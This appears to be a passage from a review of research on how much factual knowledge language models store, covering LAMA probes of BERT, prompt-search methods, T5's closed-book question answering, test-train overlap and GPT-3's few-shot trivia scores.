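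Kassner and Schütze inserted "not" into LAMA's templates to test whether it changed BERT's answers. BERT-large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". BERT-large's top word stayed the same 45% of the time for many-to-one relations and 54% of the time for many-to-many relations. The version of ELMo trained on more text did worse, with 89% and 81%. Capitals were again an exception, at 23% for BERT-large. After "The capital of X is not", models sometimes continued with "known" or "mentioned", which is reasonable because people rarely write that a city is not the capital of a country.

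The researchers suspected that negated sentences were too rare in the training text for BERT to learn negation. They tested this by training a new BERT on artificial sentences, with positive statements such as "x is good" and negative ones such as "x is not bad" equally common. Subjects in the same group shared the same properties, so the model could in principle have worked out the statements left out of training. Its accuracy was 90% on sentences it had seen but only 20% on new ones. When they then fine-tuned it to label sentences as true or false, it labelled every new sentence correctly. BERT could therefore learn negation from labelled examples, even though it had not done so by filling in blanks.

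These results weaken the claim that BERT is like a knowledge base, which would not return "fly" when asked what birds are unable to do. They don't lower BERT's score on LAMA, and a model can have stored that birds fly and still mishandle "cannot". Kassner and Schütze also point out that LAMA gives a model no way to decline to answer, and they found no probability threshold that separated BERT's valid answers from its invalid ones.

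The same paper also put a misleading word in front of statements that BERT-large had completed correctly. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", the model answered "talk". It lost about 60% of its correct answers on many-to-one and many-to-many relations when the misleading word was a wrong answer it had already ranked highly. With a random word, it lost only 22% and 27%, respectively. Putting twenty filler sentences, such as "Good to know", between the misleading word and the statement reduced the 60% loss to just over 40%.

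In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) found that such distraction depends partly on how the input is formatted. They placed a passage about a different subject, with a different answer, in front of each statement. BERT-large's P@1 dropped by 12.4 points when they ran the two together as one text, but by only 0.5 points when they marked them as separate segments. BERT had also been pre-trained to judge whether one segment follows another, which the researchers think helped it ignore unrelated passages. Their passages were less carefully chosen to mislead than Kassner and Schütze's words, so the two results are compatible.

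A more direct test of association came from Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021), in *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*. They compared BERT with fastText, a much simpler program that gives each word a single fixed vector, so that words found in similar company get similar vectors. For "Paris is the capital of ___", they took the vector **q** for Paris and chose the country whose vector **c** pointed in the most similar direction:

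$$\text{similarity}(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{c})=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{c}}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert}$$

Nothing in this formula represents "is the capital of". The only hint about the relation was the list of candidates, which contained just the objects recorded for that relation, about 150 on average. Choosing from the same lists, fastText scored 41.2% and BERT-base 39.6%. Training fastText used about 0.3% of the energy used to train BERT-base.

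FastText reached 41.2% with a vocabulary of a million word pieces. With 500,000 it scored 39.9%, barely ahead of BERT, and with BERT's own vocabulary of 30,000 it scored only 26.9%. The candidate lists also meant that it didn't have to determine what kind of word belonged in the blank, which BERT does well from the template alone. The experiment shows that a system can score about 40% on these facts just by matching things that go together, so a score of that size doesn't prove that BERT had learned the relations between them. Given fastText's larger vocabulary and the help from the candidate lists, the experiment doesn't show that it could replace BERT.

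The candidate lists also helped BERT. BERT-base scores 31.1% when choosing from the full vocabulary, so the lists added more than 8 points. Some of its errors with the full vocabulary must have been answers of the wrong kind or in the wrong form, although a short list also makes guessing easier.

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022), Elazar, Kassner and colleagues estimated how much such associations influence BERT's answers. They counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same sentence in Wikipedia and in a collection of books, which together approximate BERT's training data. Chicago, for example, was the place that appeared most often with Barack Obama, although he was born in Honolulu. The researchers then gave BERT normal templates and templates that mention the same subject but call for a different answer, such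 as "X acquired Y" in place of "X worked for Y".

An object's chance of being BERT's answer rose by 18.5 percentage points for BERT-base and 19.8 for BERT-large if it was the object that appeared most often with the subject. The chance rose by only 3.0 and 4.1 points if the object had appeared in the template's exact wording, so BERT was not mainly repeating memorized sentences. Retraining BERT on altered text would have been a cleaner experiment but far too expensive. The estimates by Elazar and colleagues instead depend on their having measured everything that affects both the word counts and BERT's answers, an assumption they call untestable.

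### Better prompts, higher scores

While these critics argued that LAMA overstated BERT's knowledge, another group argued that it understated it. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) treated LAMA's results as a lower bound and tried to raise it by rewording the prompts. BERT's top answer to "DirectX is developed by ___" was Intel, but its top answer to "___ released the DirectX" was Microsoft, which is correct. The second prompt is worse English but apparently closer to wording in the training text.

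They generated new prompts in two ways:

- They searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and the object of a known fact and kept the words that connected them. "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" yields "x was born in y".
- They translated a prompt into German and back again, which produced variants such as "x adjoins y" for "x shares a border with y".

Next, they tested the candidates on a separate set of Wikidata facts and kept those that worked best. The best single prompt for each relation raised BERT-large from 32.3% to 39.4% on T-REx. Combining several prompts, weighted using the same Wikidata facts, raised it to 43.9%, well above the extracted knowledge base's 33.8%. BERT-base rose from 31.1% to 39.6%. Even a one-word change could make a large difference, as when replacing "plays in" with "plays at" added 23 points for athletes' positions.

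If a fact counted as known whenever any of the prompts produced it, BERT-large would score 56.1%. That number is an unreliable estimate of what BERT had stored, because with dozens of attempts per fact, some guesses will be right by luck.

Jiang and colleagues also noticed that the answers in T-REx are lopsided. More than half the people in the native-language relation speak French, for example. They therefore computed a stricter score that gives every distinct answer equal weight. In a hypothetical sample of 100 people, 60 speak French and the other 40 each speak a different language. A model that always answers French would score 60% on the ordinary measure but only 2.4% on the stricter one, because it is right for one of 41 languages.

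On the stricter score, constant guessing fell from 22.0% to 2.2%, while BERT-large with the hand-written prompts still scored 25.7%. This is some of the best evidence that BERT was doing more than repeating common answers. The combined prompts raised BERT-large's score to 30.7%, a gain of 5 points compared with nearly 12 on the ordinary score, so much of the improvement on the ordinary score came from common answers.

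Wording still affects measurements of knowledge in current models. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that rewording only the wrong options in multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, by about 12 or 13% in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Frontier models showed the same sensitivity.

### What the prompts had learned

Choosing a prompt by its results on known facts creates a new problem, because the prompt may pick up information from those facts. Researchers had assumed this couldn't happen if the practice facts and the test facts didn't overlap, since learning that Dante was born in Florence shouldn't help anyone guess where John Donne was born.

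Zhong and colleagues showed that training on the practice facts can help even without a language model. They trained a simple statistical program on those facts, and it learned which answers were common and which words in a subject's name went with which answers. It got 24.6% of the T-REx facts right. For the "member of" relation, it scored nearly 60%, apparently because it had learned to answer "FIFA" for any subject with "football" in its name.

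They also developed their own prompt-search method, OptiPrompt. A language model converts each word of its input into a vector, and OptiPrompt adjusts such vectors directly, instead of searching for words, until the model gives the right answers for the practice facts. This raised BERT-base's score to 48.6%. But when the researchers replaced all of BERT's parameters with random numbers, so that it could not have stored any facts, OptiPrompt still found prompts that produced some correct answers. In most of these cases, the prompt made the model give the most common answer.

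Other methods did this as well. AutoPrompt, which Shin and colleagues introduced in 2020, searches for the most effective string of words, however odd. Its prompt for the positions people held included the words "explorers voting municipal", and BERT answered "bishop" for every person.

Zhong and colleagues divided the facts in T-REx into easy and hard ones to separate recall from what the prompts had learned. They counted a fact as easy if the simple program could predict it, or if BERT could do so after its parameters or word vectors were randomized and it was fine-tuned on the practice facts. About 31% of the facts were easy. The table shows BERT-base's accuracy in percent.

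| Prompts | All facts | Easy | Hard | LAMA-UHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 | 21.8 |
| Best single prompt from Jiang and colleagues | 34.1 | 47.0 | 25.6 | 28.7 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 | 31.3 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 | 38.4 |

AutoPrompt gained 11 points overall over the hand-written prompts but only 2.4 on the hard facts, so most of its advantage probably did not come from recall. OptiPrompt gained 34 points on the easy facts and nearly 9 on the hard ones. With OptiPrompt, BERT correctly placed the Norwegian politician Francis Hagerup in Oslo and the Canadian prime minister William Lyon Mackenzie King in Ottawa. The prompts from Jiang and colleagues had produced London for both. But with OptiPrompt, BERT also placed Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica, which is the answer for 72% of the practice facts about continents.

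The gain on hard facts at least partly supports the original lower-bound argument, since hand-written prompts seem to miss facts that BERT has stored. Zhong and colleagues warn that some hard facts may still be predictable in ways their controls didn't catch. But BERT may also have stored many of the easy facts, since a fact that is easy to guess can still be stored.

### A test with evenly spread answers

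Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, argued that even the hand-written prompts owed much of their success to happening to fit the data. They built a second test from Wikidata, called WIKI-UNI, which has the same 41 relations as T-REx but makes every answer to a relation equally common. The five most common answers to a relation cover 48% of the facts on average in T-REx and 8% in WIKI-UNI.

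BERT-large's answers hardly changed. Its five most frequent answers made up 58% of its predictions on T-REx and 52% on WIKI-UNI, where they were usually wrong. Its P@1 fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. The researchers then masked the subject as well, leaving only "___ was born in ___", to see which answers BERT favored without it. In more than half the relations, the distribution of these answers correlated strongly with the distribution when the subject was included.

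This also explains why some of the more successful prompts worked. For the relation between people and the cities where they worked, "x used to work in y" scored 11% on T-REx, while "x was born in y" scored 40%. The second prompt describes the wrong relation, but the cities BERT predicts from it happen to match the most common answers in the data. Across the sets of prompts that Cao and colleagues compared, scores rose as BERT's predictions for prompts without a subject got closer to the distribution of correct answers.

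They concluded that models like BERT could not serve as reliable knowledge bases when queried this way. But their own figures give a less bleak estimate of how much BERT had learned. Someone who always gave the same answer would score 22.0% on T-REx and 1.7% on WIKI-UNI. BERT-large scored about 1.4 times as high as that on T-REx and nearly ten times as high on WIKI-UNI, so the subject of the sentence clearly affected its answers. WIKI-UNI also gives more weight to uncommon answers, which BERT had seen less often and would get wrong more often even if it never guessed. However, the test still includes names that hint at the answer, which raise the score.

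Removing names that hint at the answer, or evening out how often each answer appears, lowers BERT's LAMA score by roughly 10 to 14 points. Better prompts raise it by as much as 17 points on the full set, but by less than 9 on the facts that Zhong and colleagues couldn't predict from other facts. These numbers can't be added together, because they come from different sets of facts and two sizes of BERT. None of the corrections reduces the score to zero, and even after the most favorable one, BERT still gets about half of the one-word answers wrong.

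Researchers who agreed on the scores could still disagree about how to describe them. *BERT-kNN* (2020), which presents a version of BERT with a search component, dismisses BERT's knowledge as "mainly based on guessing", because BERT had been trained on Wikipedia but still failed to produce facts that a search of Wikipedia found. By then, the LAMA researchers had also become more doubtful. In their May 2020 paper, Petroni and colleagues cited both the name filter and the negation test, and wrote that a model with a fixed number of parameters was unlikely to store and retrieve facts reliably and "with sufficient precision", though they did not say how much precision would be sufficient.

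## T5 answers questions from memory

LAMA limited every answer to a single token, so it couldn't show whether a language model could answer an ordinary question in its own words. In February 2020, Adam Roberts, Colin Raffel and Noam Shazeer of Google tested this with T5, a model that writes text of any length. They fine-tuned T5 on thousands of questions and answers, gave it no documents, and compared its scores with those of systems that search Wikipedia. The largest version, with 11 billion parameters, did about as well as the best search systems of 2019.

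Six months later, another group found that about 30% of the test questions were near copies of questions in the training data. T5 could have learned those answers during fine-tuning, so its scores overstate how much it remembered from pre-training.

### From filling gaps to answering questions

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduced T5, a single model for many language tasks. For every task, T5 takes text as input and produces text as output. For example, given "translate English to German: That is good.", it should produce "Das ist gut."

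The researchers pre-trained T5 on about 750 gigabytes of English web text, which they had cleaned of menus, error messages and other unwanted text. The training procedure deletes 15% of the tokens at random and replaces each unbroken run of deleted tokens with one marker. In the paper's example, "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week" loses "for inviting" and "last". T5 receives "Thank you ___ me to your party ___ week" and has to write the missing words for each gap in order.

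BERT's input has one mask for each hidden token, so it shows how long the missing phrase is. T5's input has a single marker for a gap of any length, so the model must predict the length as well as the words. That makes T5's task closer to answering a question, where the answer may be "8" or "Sir Cloudesley Shovell".

Roberts and Raffel (2020) give the example "On what date did Hurricane Connie occur?" in *Exploring Transfer Learning with T5*, a post on Google's research blog. For reading comprehension, researchers had trained T5 to find "August 3rd, 1955" in the Wikipedia article about the hurricane. In the new experiment, T5 had to produce the date without the article.

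Fine-tuning trains T5 to answer in the expected form, such as a short name or date. It can also teach T5 new facts, because each training question comes with its answer.

Roberts and colleagues trained some of their T5 models for another 100,000 steps between pre-training and fine-tuning. This stage used salient span masking, a technique from Google's retrieval-augmented model REALM that hides only names and dates in sentences from Wikipedia. "Dante was born in Florence in 1265" might lose "Florence" or "1265" but never "was". Random gaps often fall on words like "for", which a model can fill in without any factual knowledge. The researchers also tried random gaps on the same sentences, which helped less, so the benefit came largely from the choice of what to hide and not just from more training on Wikipedia.

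### Scores from 220 million to 11 billion parameters

The table gives exact-match scores in percent from the final version of the paper, October 2020. T5.1.1 is a later variant of T5. The systems that look things up are DrQA and six newer ones, published in 2019 and 2020 by Lee, Min (two systems), Asai, Guu (REALM), Karpukhin (DPR, or Dense Passage Retrieval) and their colleagues. TriviaQA has two columns because most look-up systems were scored on a public set of questions, while the answers to the official test are secret.

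| System | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA, public set | TriviaQA, official test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed-book** | | | | |
| T5, 220 million parameters | 25.9 | 27.9 | 23.8 | 29.1 |
| T5, 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 28.7 | 35.9 |
| T5, 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 35.1 | 43.4 |
| T5, 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| T5, 11 billion, with salient span masking | 34.8 | 40.8 | 51.0 | 60.5 |
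| T5.1.1, 11 billion | 32.8 | 35.6 | 42.9 | 52.5 |
| T5.1.1, 11 billion, with salient span masking | 35.2 | 42.8 | 51.9 | 61.6 |
| **Open-book** | | | | |
| DrQA (2017) | – | 20.7 | – | – |
| Lee and colleagues (2019) | 33.3 | 36.4 | 47.1 | – |
| Min and colleagues (2019), first system | 28.1 | – | 50.9 | – |
| Min and colleagues (2019), second system | 31.8 | 31.6 | 55.4 | – |
| Asai and colleagues (2019) | 32.6 | – | – | – |
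| REALM (2020) | 40.4 | 40.7 | – | – |
| DPR (2020) | 41.5 | 42.4 | 57.9 | – |

Every increase in T5's size raised every score. The largest model has 50 times as many parameters as the smallest, and each doubling in size added an average of 1.2 percentage points on Natural Questions and 3.7 on the official TriviaQA test. Salient span masking then added 2.2 points on Natural Questions, nearly twice the average gain from a doubling, and more than 10 on the TriviaQA test.

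T5's 60.5% on TriviaQA is not directly comparable with DPR's 57.9%, because the two scores come from different sets of questions. On the public questions that DPR answered, T5 scored 51.0%. Without salient span masking, T5 scored slightly below another closed-book system in the paper's table, by Févry and colleagues, which scored 43.2% on the public set. That system learns a separate vector for each person, place or thing.

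The original T5's pre-training also included labelled examples of other tasks, among them SQuAD with its Wikipedia paragraphs, which gave it an advantage over a model trained only to fill in gaps. T5.1.1 was pre-trained without labelled examples and did about as well, so the scores don't depend on that advantage.

The increase over GPT-2 is much harder to interpret. GPT-2 had answered 4.1% of Natural Questions correctly, while even the smallest T5, with about a seventh as many parameters, answered 25.9%. But T5 had been fine-tuned on tens of thousands of such questions, and Raffel and colleagues' filters did not remove Wikipedia from its training text. GPT-2 had neither advantage, so the 30% that T5 reached with 3 billion parameters doesn't test the earlier extrapolation from GPT-2's scores.

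Roberts and colleagues acknowledged that only the largest models were competitive when answering from memory, and that these needed a lot of computation to run. They also noted that a system that searches Wikipedia can show the passage it used, whereas T5 gives no source and makes up realistic-looking answers when its confidence is low.

### Checking the wrong answers by hand

The researchers read 150 answers to Natural Questions that exact-match scoring had marked wrong, to estimate how often it rejected acceptable answers. They found that 93 of the answers (62%) were wrong. Another 20 differed from the reference answer only in phrasing, and 20 were correct answers that the annotators had left out. The remaining 17 were responses to questions that had no definite answer without more context. One such question asked for the latest version of Microsoft Office 2010, which depends on when the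 question is asked.

They then recalculated T5's accuracy, counting the 40 acceptable answers as correct and leaving out unanswerable questions. If *s* is the original score as a fraction, the corrected score is

$$s'=\frac{s+\frac{40}{150}(1-s)}{1-\frac{17}{150}(1-s)}$$

The numerator adds the correct answers that exact match missed, and the denominator excludes the unanswerable questions. Roberts and colleagues report a corrected score of 57.8%, which by this formula corresponds to an original score of about 37%.

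With a sample of only 150, the corrected score could easily be off by five points in either direction. The researchers were also judging their own model. But five points is small next to the 21-point correction, so exact match clearly understated how many questions T5 got right.

The 57.8% can't be compared with DPR's 41.5%, because nobody corrected DPR's score in the same way. Systems that copy answers from Wikipedia are more likely to match the reference wording, because annotators also took the reference answers from there. Roberts and colleagues expected a hand check to raise these systems' scores too, but by less than T5's.

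### What the researchers had expected

All three researchers had worked on the original T5 paper, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, which was published four months before the closed-book results. None of the dozens of tasks it covers is answering factual questions without a passage. Its closing discussion describes filling in gaps as a simplistic technique that "may not be a very efficient way to teach the model general-purpose knowledge". That sentence was already in the October 2019 version, so the expectation was written down before the closed-book results.

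It is a weak one, however. The paper uses "knowledge" loosely, for anything from spelling to the fact that a tuba is too big for most backpacks. Its specific criticism is that T5 needed to train on a trillion tokens. A model that learns many facts from that much text may still be learning them inefficiently, so the closed-book scores don't contradict the criticism.

According to a footnote in the closed-book paper, Shazeer suggested trying T5 on closed-book question answering and ran the first experiments, on TriviaQA, which showed that larger models did better. He presumably thought it might work, but the footnote includes no prediction. In their blog post, Roberts and Raffel call the task "novel" for T5 and say the model is "surprisingly good" at it. They add that the T5 team lost to the model in a pub trivia challenge. Both the footnote and the post were written after the results were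 known.

The paper went through four versions between February 10 and October 5, 2020. According to the first abstract, the method "scales surprisingly well with model size" and does better on Natural Questions and WebQuestions than models that look things up. The final abstract says only that the method scales with model size and performs competitively with such models.

The change came without explanation, but the scores show that the first claim had become hard to defend. In their post of February 24, Roberts and Raffel report that the 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 34.5% on Natural Questions and 37.4% on WebQuestions, about a point above the system by Lee and colleagues on each. In the final table, T5 without salient span masking scores 32.6% and 37.2%, which puts it slightly behind that system on Natural Questions. The table also includes REALM and DPR, which both beat every version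 of T5 on Natural Questions. On WebQuestions, the best T5.1.1 model still leads DPR by 0.4 points.

Outside Google, Andrews and Witteveen had doubted that it was practical to store a large knowledge base in a model's parameters, and Dinan and colleagues had called retrieval "vital" for answering questions. T5's scores seemed to be evidence against both views, as long as the scores measured what T5 had learned in pre-training.

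### Test questions that repeat training questions

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel challenged that assumption in August 2020 in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*. The creators of all three question sets had split their questions at random into training and test sets. No question appeared word for word in both, but many appeared in both with slightly different wording. For example, the test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" closely matched the training question "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

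To count such pairs, the researchers took 1,000 test questions from each set. For each one, a program listed up to 50 training questions with similar answers, and a person judged whether any of them meant the same thing. They found a match for 32.5% of the questions from Natural Questions, 33.6% from TriviaQA and 27.5% from WebQuestions. Of 100 repeated questions they examined more closely, 81 differed from a training question by only a word or two.

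A test question can also be new but have an answer that T5 saw in fine-tuning. "Who was president after Franklin D. Roosevelt?" is easier if "Harry S. Truman" was the answer to a different training question. Counting repeated questions, the answer appears in the training set for 63.6% of test questions in Natural Questions, 71.7% in TriviaQA and 57.9% in WebQuestions.

Lewis and colleagues then scored several systems separately on these groups of questions. The table compares T5 with BART, a smaller closed-book model, with DPR, and with a program that finds the most similar training question and repeats its answer. That program can answer correctly only if the answer is in the training set. Lewis and colleagues left out T5's TriviaQA results because its training and test questions were divided differently.

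| System | Natural Questions: repeated question | New question, familiar answer | New question, new answer | WebQuestions: repeated question | New question, familiar answer | New question, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion, with salient span masking | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 | 82.1 | 44.5 | 22.0 |
| BART | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 71.5 | 20.7 | 1.6 |
| Most similar training question | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 78.8 | 17.1 | 0.0 |
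| DPR (open-book) | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 | 74.1 | 39.8 | 22.2 |

On Natural Questions, T5 got more than three-quarters of the repeated questions right but fewer than one in ten of the questions with new answers. Weighted by the size of each group, these scores suggest that about 70% of its correct answers were to repeated questions. On WebQuestions the share was about half.

T5 might have answered many of the repeated questions correctly without having seen them in training, especially since questions that several people ask tend to be about well-known things. The questions with new answers are also harder in themselves. Lewis and colleagues point out that answers such as countries, small numbers and celebrities are usually in the training set, so the new answers are more obscure. DPR could search Wikipedia and still got only 19.3% of the questions with new answers right on Natural Questions.

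BART did very badly on the same group, and its overall score on Natural Questions (26.5%) was slightly lower than that of the program that copies the answer to the most similar question (26.7%). Lewis and colleagues concluded that BART could only memorize pairs of questions and answers. T5 could do more, because it sometimes gave correct answers that were not in its fine-tuning data.

### BART and the SQuAD questions

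In *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021) looked for a test with less overlap between its training and test sets. They chose SQuAD, keeping the questions and removing the paragraphs. Only about 1% of its test questions repeat a training question, and 24% have an answer that appears in the training set. They wanted to test T5 but used BART because it needed less computing power.

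After fine-tuning, BART scored 30.0% on WebQuestions, 24.9% on TriviaQA, 23.0% on Natural Questions and 1.5% on SQuAD. On WebQuestions, 604 of its 609 correct answers also appeared as answers in the training set. The other five combined words from the training answers and the question.

Overlap probably explains only part of the drop on SQuAD, because many of its questions are ambiguous without the paragraphs they were written about, so BART's score of 1.5% is not a fair measure of how much it remembered.

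Wang and colleagues then ran a more informative experiment that controlled what BART had read. They trained it further on SQuAD's paragraphs with random gaps, then tested it on the same paragraphs with the answers to the questions blanked out, a task they called reciting. BART got credit only if it filled in the answer and reproduced the words that followed it.

With 20 paragraphs, BART recited 87.3% of the answers correctly. That fell to 66.3% with 547 paragraphs, 34.3% with 1,094, and 3.9% with 6,020. The researchers took this as a sign that BART had a weak capacity for storing facts. The drop may also reflect how they trained it, since BART had already learned from far more text in pre-training, though it had presumably seen most individual facts there in more than one place.

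BART often failed to answer questions using facts it could reproduce. The researchers took the model trained on 547 paragraphs, fine-tuned it on questions about some of them, and tested it on questions about the others. By human judgment, it answered 6.9% correctly, although it had reproduced 66.3% of the answers before fine-tuning. With 20 paragraphs it answered 30% correctly, but that test had only ten questions.

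BART was trained on text saying that people often abbreviate Southern California as "SoCal", but when asked for the abbreviation, it answered "Southern California". When the researchers instead trained it to write out the relevant paragraph before answering, it got this question right. Its accuracy rose from 6.5% to 20.4% with 160 paragraphs and from 6.9% to 11.8% with 547.

Fine-tuning on questions also appeared to make BART forget. With 160 paragraphs, its reciting score fell from 72.6% to 10.9%. But when the researchers marked every input as either a passage or a question to distinguish the two tasks, the score fell only from 79.6% to 51.4%, so much of the apparent forgetting was avoidable. BART may still have stored some of the facts that it no longer produced when asked to recite.

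These results show that a closed-book score can be low even when a model has stored the facts. They are weaker evidence of how many facts T5 had stored, because BART has about 400 million parameters and T5 did more than ten times as well as BART on new questions with new answers.

### T5 on new questions only

The figures from Lewis and colleagues make it possible to estimate what T5 would have scored without the repeated questions. On Natural Questions, new questions with familiar answers make up 31.1% of the test, and those with new answers 36.4%. T5's score on the two groups together is

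$$\frac{31.1\times 22.2+36.4\times 9.4}{31.1+36.4}\approx 15$$

This is less than half of the 36.6% the same model scored on the whole test. By the same calculation, DPR falls from 41.3% to about 26%. Fusion-in-Decoder, the strongest open-book system Lewis and colleagues tested, reads 100 passages for each question and falls from 51.4% to about 41%. T5 looked competitive with DPR on Natural Questions largely because both did well on repeated questions.

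On WebQuestions, by contrast, T5 scores about 31% on the new questions, DPR about 30%, and RAG, another open-book system that Lewis and colleagues tested, about 31%. The claim that T5 was competitive holds up here, even though the other two could search Wikipedia. The estimates are rough, and T5 had a small advantage because Lewis and colleagues used a version also trained on the development questions, which are normally kept aside for tuning. That gave it about 10% more training data, possibly including a few more repeats of test questions.

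The claim that recall improves with size is harder to check, because Lewis and colleagues tested only the largest T5. The smallest T5 had scored 25.9% on Natural Questions, slightly below the 26.7% scored by the program that copied the answer to the most similar training question. The smallest T5 could therefore have reached its score with little knowledge from pre-training. Larger models may also be better at memorizing training questions, which may explain some of the rise from 25.9% to 32.6%.

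The gains from salient span masking are better evidence that T5 was recalling facts from its earlier training. Salient span masking used sentences from Wikipedia and no questions, and the fine-tuning afterwards was unchanged, yet the 11-billion-parameter model scored higher on all three question sets. Better memory for the fine-tuning questions is unlikely to explain the whole gain, which was nearly 9 points on the public TriviaQA set.

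T5 matched two open-book systems on WebQuestions without retrieving anything, which counts against Dinan and colleagues' remark that retrieval is "vital". The remark has more support on new questions from Natural Questions, where DPR answered nearly twice as many correctly as T5, and Fusion-in-Decoder nearly three times as many.

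## GPT-3 answers questions without being trained to

T5's scores were hard to interpret because its fine-tuning data included near copies of many test questions. In May 2020, three months after the T5 results, OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which tested GPT-3 on the same three sets of questions without fine-tuning it. GPT-3 beat T5 by a wide margin on TriviaQA but did worse on Natural Questions.

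Like GPT-2, GPT-3 predicts the next token, but it has 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many. Its training text was mostly filtered web pages, along with books and English Wikipedia. GPT-2's training text had excluded Wikipedia. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters. All eight models trained on 300 billion tokens, so differences between their scores come mainly from size.

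### Zero, one or 64 examples

In the zero-shot setting, the prompt contains a question and no solved examples. The one-shot setting adds one question with its answer, and the few-shot setting adds as many as fit, which was 64 for these tests. Brown and colleagues drew the examples at random from each set's training questions. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) illustrates this with a prompt that pairs France with Paris, Spain with Madrid and Lithuania with Vilnius, then asks for the capital of Brazil. The model's parameters don't change, so nothing carries over to the next prompt.

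Sixty-four examples can show a model that the answer should be short, or that a surname is enough, but they can't teach it the answers to thousands of unrelated questions.

The table gives exact-match scores in percent. RAG, the open-book system, could search Wikipedia. The T5 scores are the ones Brown and colleagues cite, and on two of the sets they are slightly higher than those in the final T5 paper.

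| System | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, zero-shot | 64.3 | 14.6 | 14.4 |
| GPT-3, one-shot | 68.0 | 23.0 | 25.3 |
| GPT-3, few-shot | 71.2 | 29.9 | 41.5 |
| T5, 11 billion, fine-tuned | 50.1 | 34.5 | 37.4 |
| T5 with salient span masking, fine-tuned | 60.5 | 36.6 | 44.7 |
| RAG, fine-tuned, open-book | 68.0 | 44.5 | 45.5 |

On TriviaQA, GPT-3 beat both versions of T5 with no examples and beat RAG with 64. Its zero-shot scores on the other two sets were poor, but examples doubled its score on Natural Questions and nearly tripled it on WebQuestions. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions in these two sets, or the style of their answers, were unlike most of GPT-3's training text.

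GPT-3 answered one in seven of the WebQuestions correctly when the prompt contained no examples, and two in five when examples made the task clearer. Its parameters were the same in both tests, so someone who had run only the first would have underestimated how many questions it could answer.

### Scores across eight sizes

| Parameters | TriviaQA, zero-shot | TriviaQA, few-shot | Natural Questions, few-shot | WebQuestions, few-shot |
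|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 4.2 | 7.0 | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| 350 million | 7.6 | 16.3 | 4.5 | 12.6 |
| 760 million | 14.0 | 26.5 | 7.9 | 15.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.7 | 32.1 | 9.7 | 19.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 31.3 | 42.3 | 13.2 | 24.8 |
| 6.7 billion | 38.7 | 51.6 | 17.0 | 27.7 |
| 13 billion | 41.8 | 57.5 | 21.0 | 33.5 |
| 175 billion | 64.3 | 71.2 | 29.9 | 41.5 |

Every few-shot score rises with each increase in model size. Brown and colleagues took the TriviaQA results as a sign that language models "continue to absorb knowledge as their capacity increases".

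In a second essay, *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), nostalgebraist pointed out that such gains may also occur because a larger model is better at guessing what the person writing the prompt wants. The essay cites experiments by another blogger, janus, on translation from French. When GPT-3 failed without examples, it often produced a blank line or more French instead of attempting a translation.

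This probably explains much of the gain from adding examples, but it explains less of the gain from size. After 64 solved trivia questions, even a fairly small model has plenty of evidence that it should give a short answer. Yet the few-shot score on TriviaQA more than doubles between 1.3 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the larger model was almost certainly recalling more facts. We can't tell from the scores whether it had stored more facts or was better at producing the ones it had stored.

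The table's few-shot column is the right comparison for GPT-2's 4.1% on Natural Questions, because GPT-2's prompt also included sample questions. The 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 9.7%, more than twice GPT-2's score, even though it had slightly fewer parameters. Size can't explain that difference, but one likely reason is that GPT-3's training text included Wikipedia.

Both curves that fit GPT-2's scores would have forecast GPT-3's score poorly. Extended to 175 billion parameters, the curve that multiplies the score at each doubling in model size gives about 90%, and the one that adds a fixed number of points gives about 10%. GPT-3 scored 29.9%. Within the GPT-3 family, gains on Natural Questions were closer to the additive pattern, but they averaged 2.7 points per doubling instead of the 0.9 in the curve fitted to GPT-2.

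### Checking for test questions in the training data

GPT-3 had not been fine-tuned on questions, but its training text came from the web, where quiz questions and their answers are easy to find. Before training, Brown and colleagues tried to delete passages that overlapped with their tests. A bug left some of them in, and retraining would have cost too much, so they measured the effect of the overlap afterwards.

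"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" flagged a test question if a run of its words also appeared anywhere in the training text. The run was 8 words long for WebQuestions, 10 for TriviaQA and 11 for Natural Questions. The paper then compared scores on all the questions with scores on the unflagged ones.

| Question set | Questions | Flagged | Score on flagged | Score on unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
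| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 52 | 32.7 | 29.8 |
| WebQuestions | 2,032 | 428 | 41.6 | 41.5 |
| TriviaQA | 7,993 | 1,390 | 70.8 | 71.3 |

On WebQuestions and TriviaQA, the flagged questions were no easier for GPT-3 than the rest. On Natural Questions they were slightly easier, but there were too few of them to affect the overall score. This rules out a large effect from verbatim copies.

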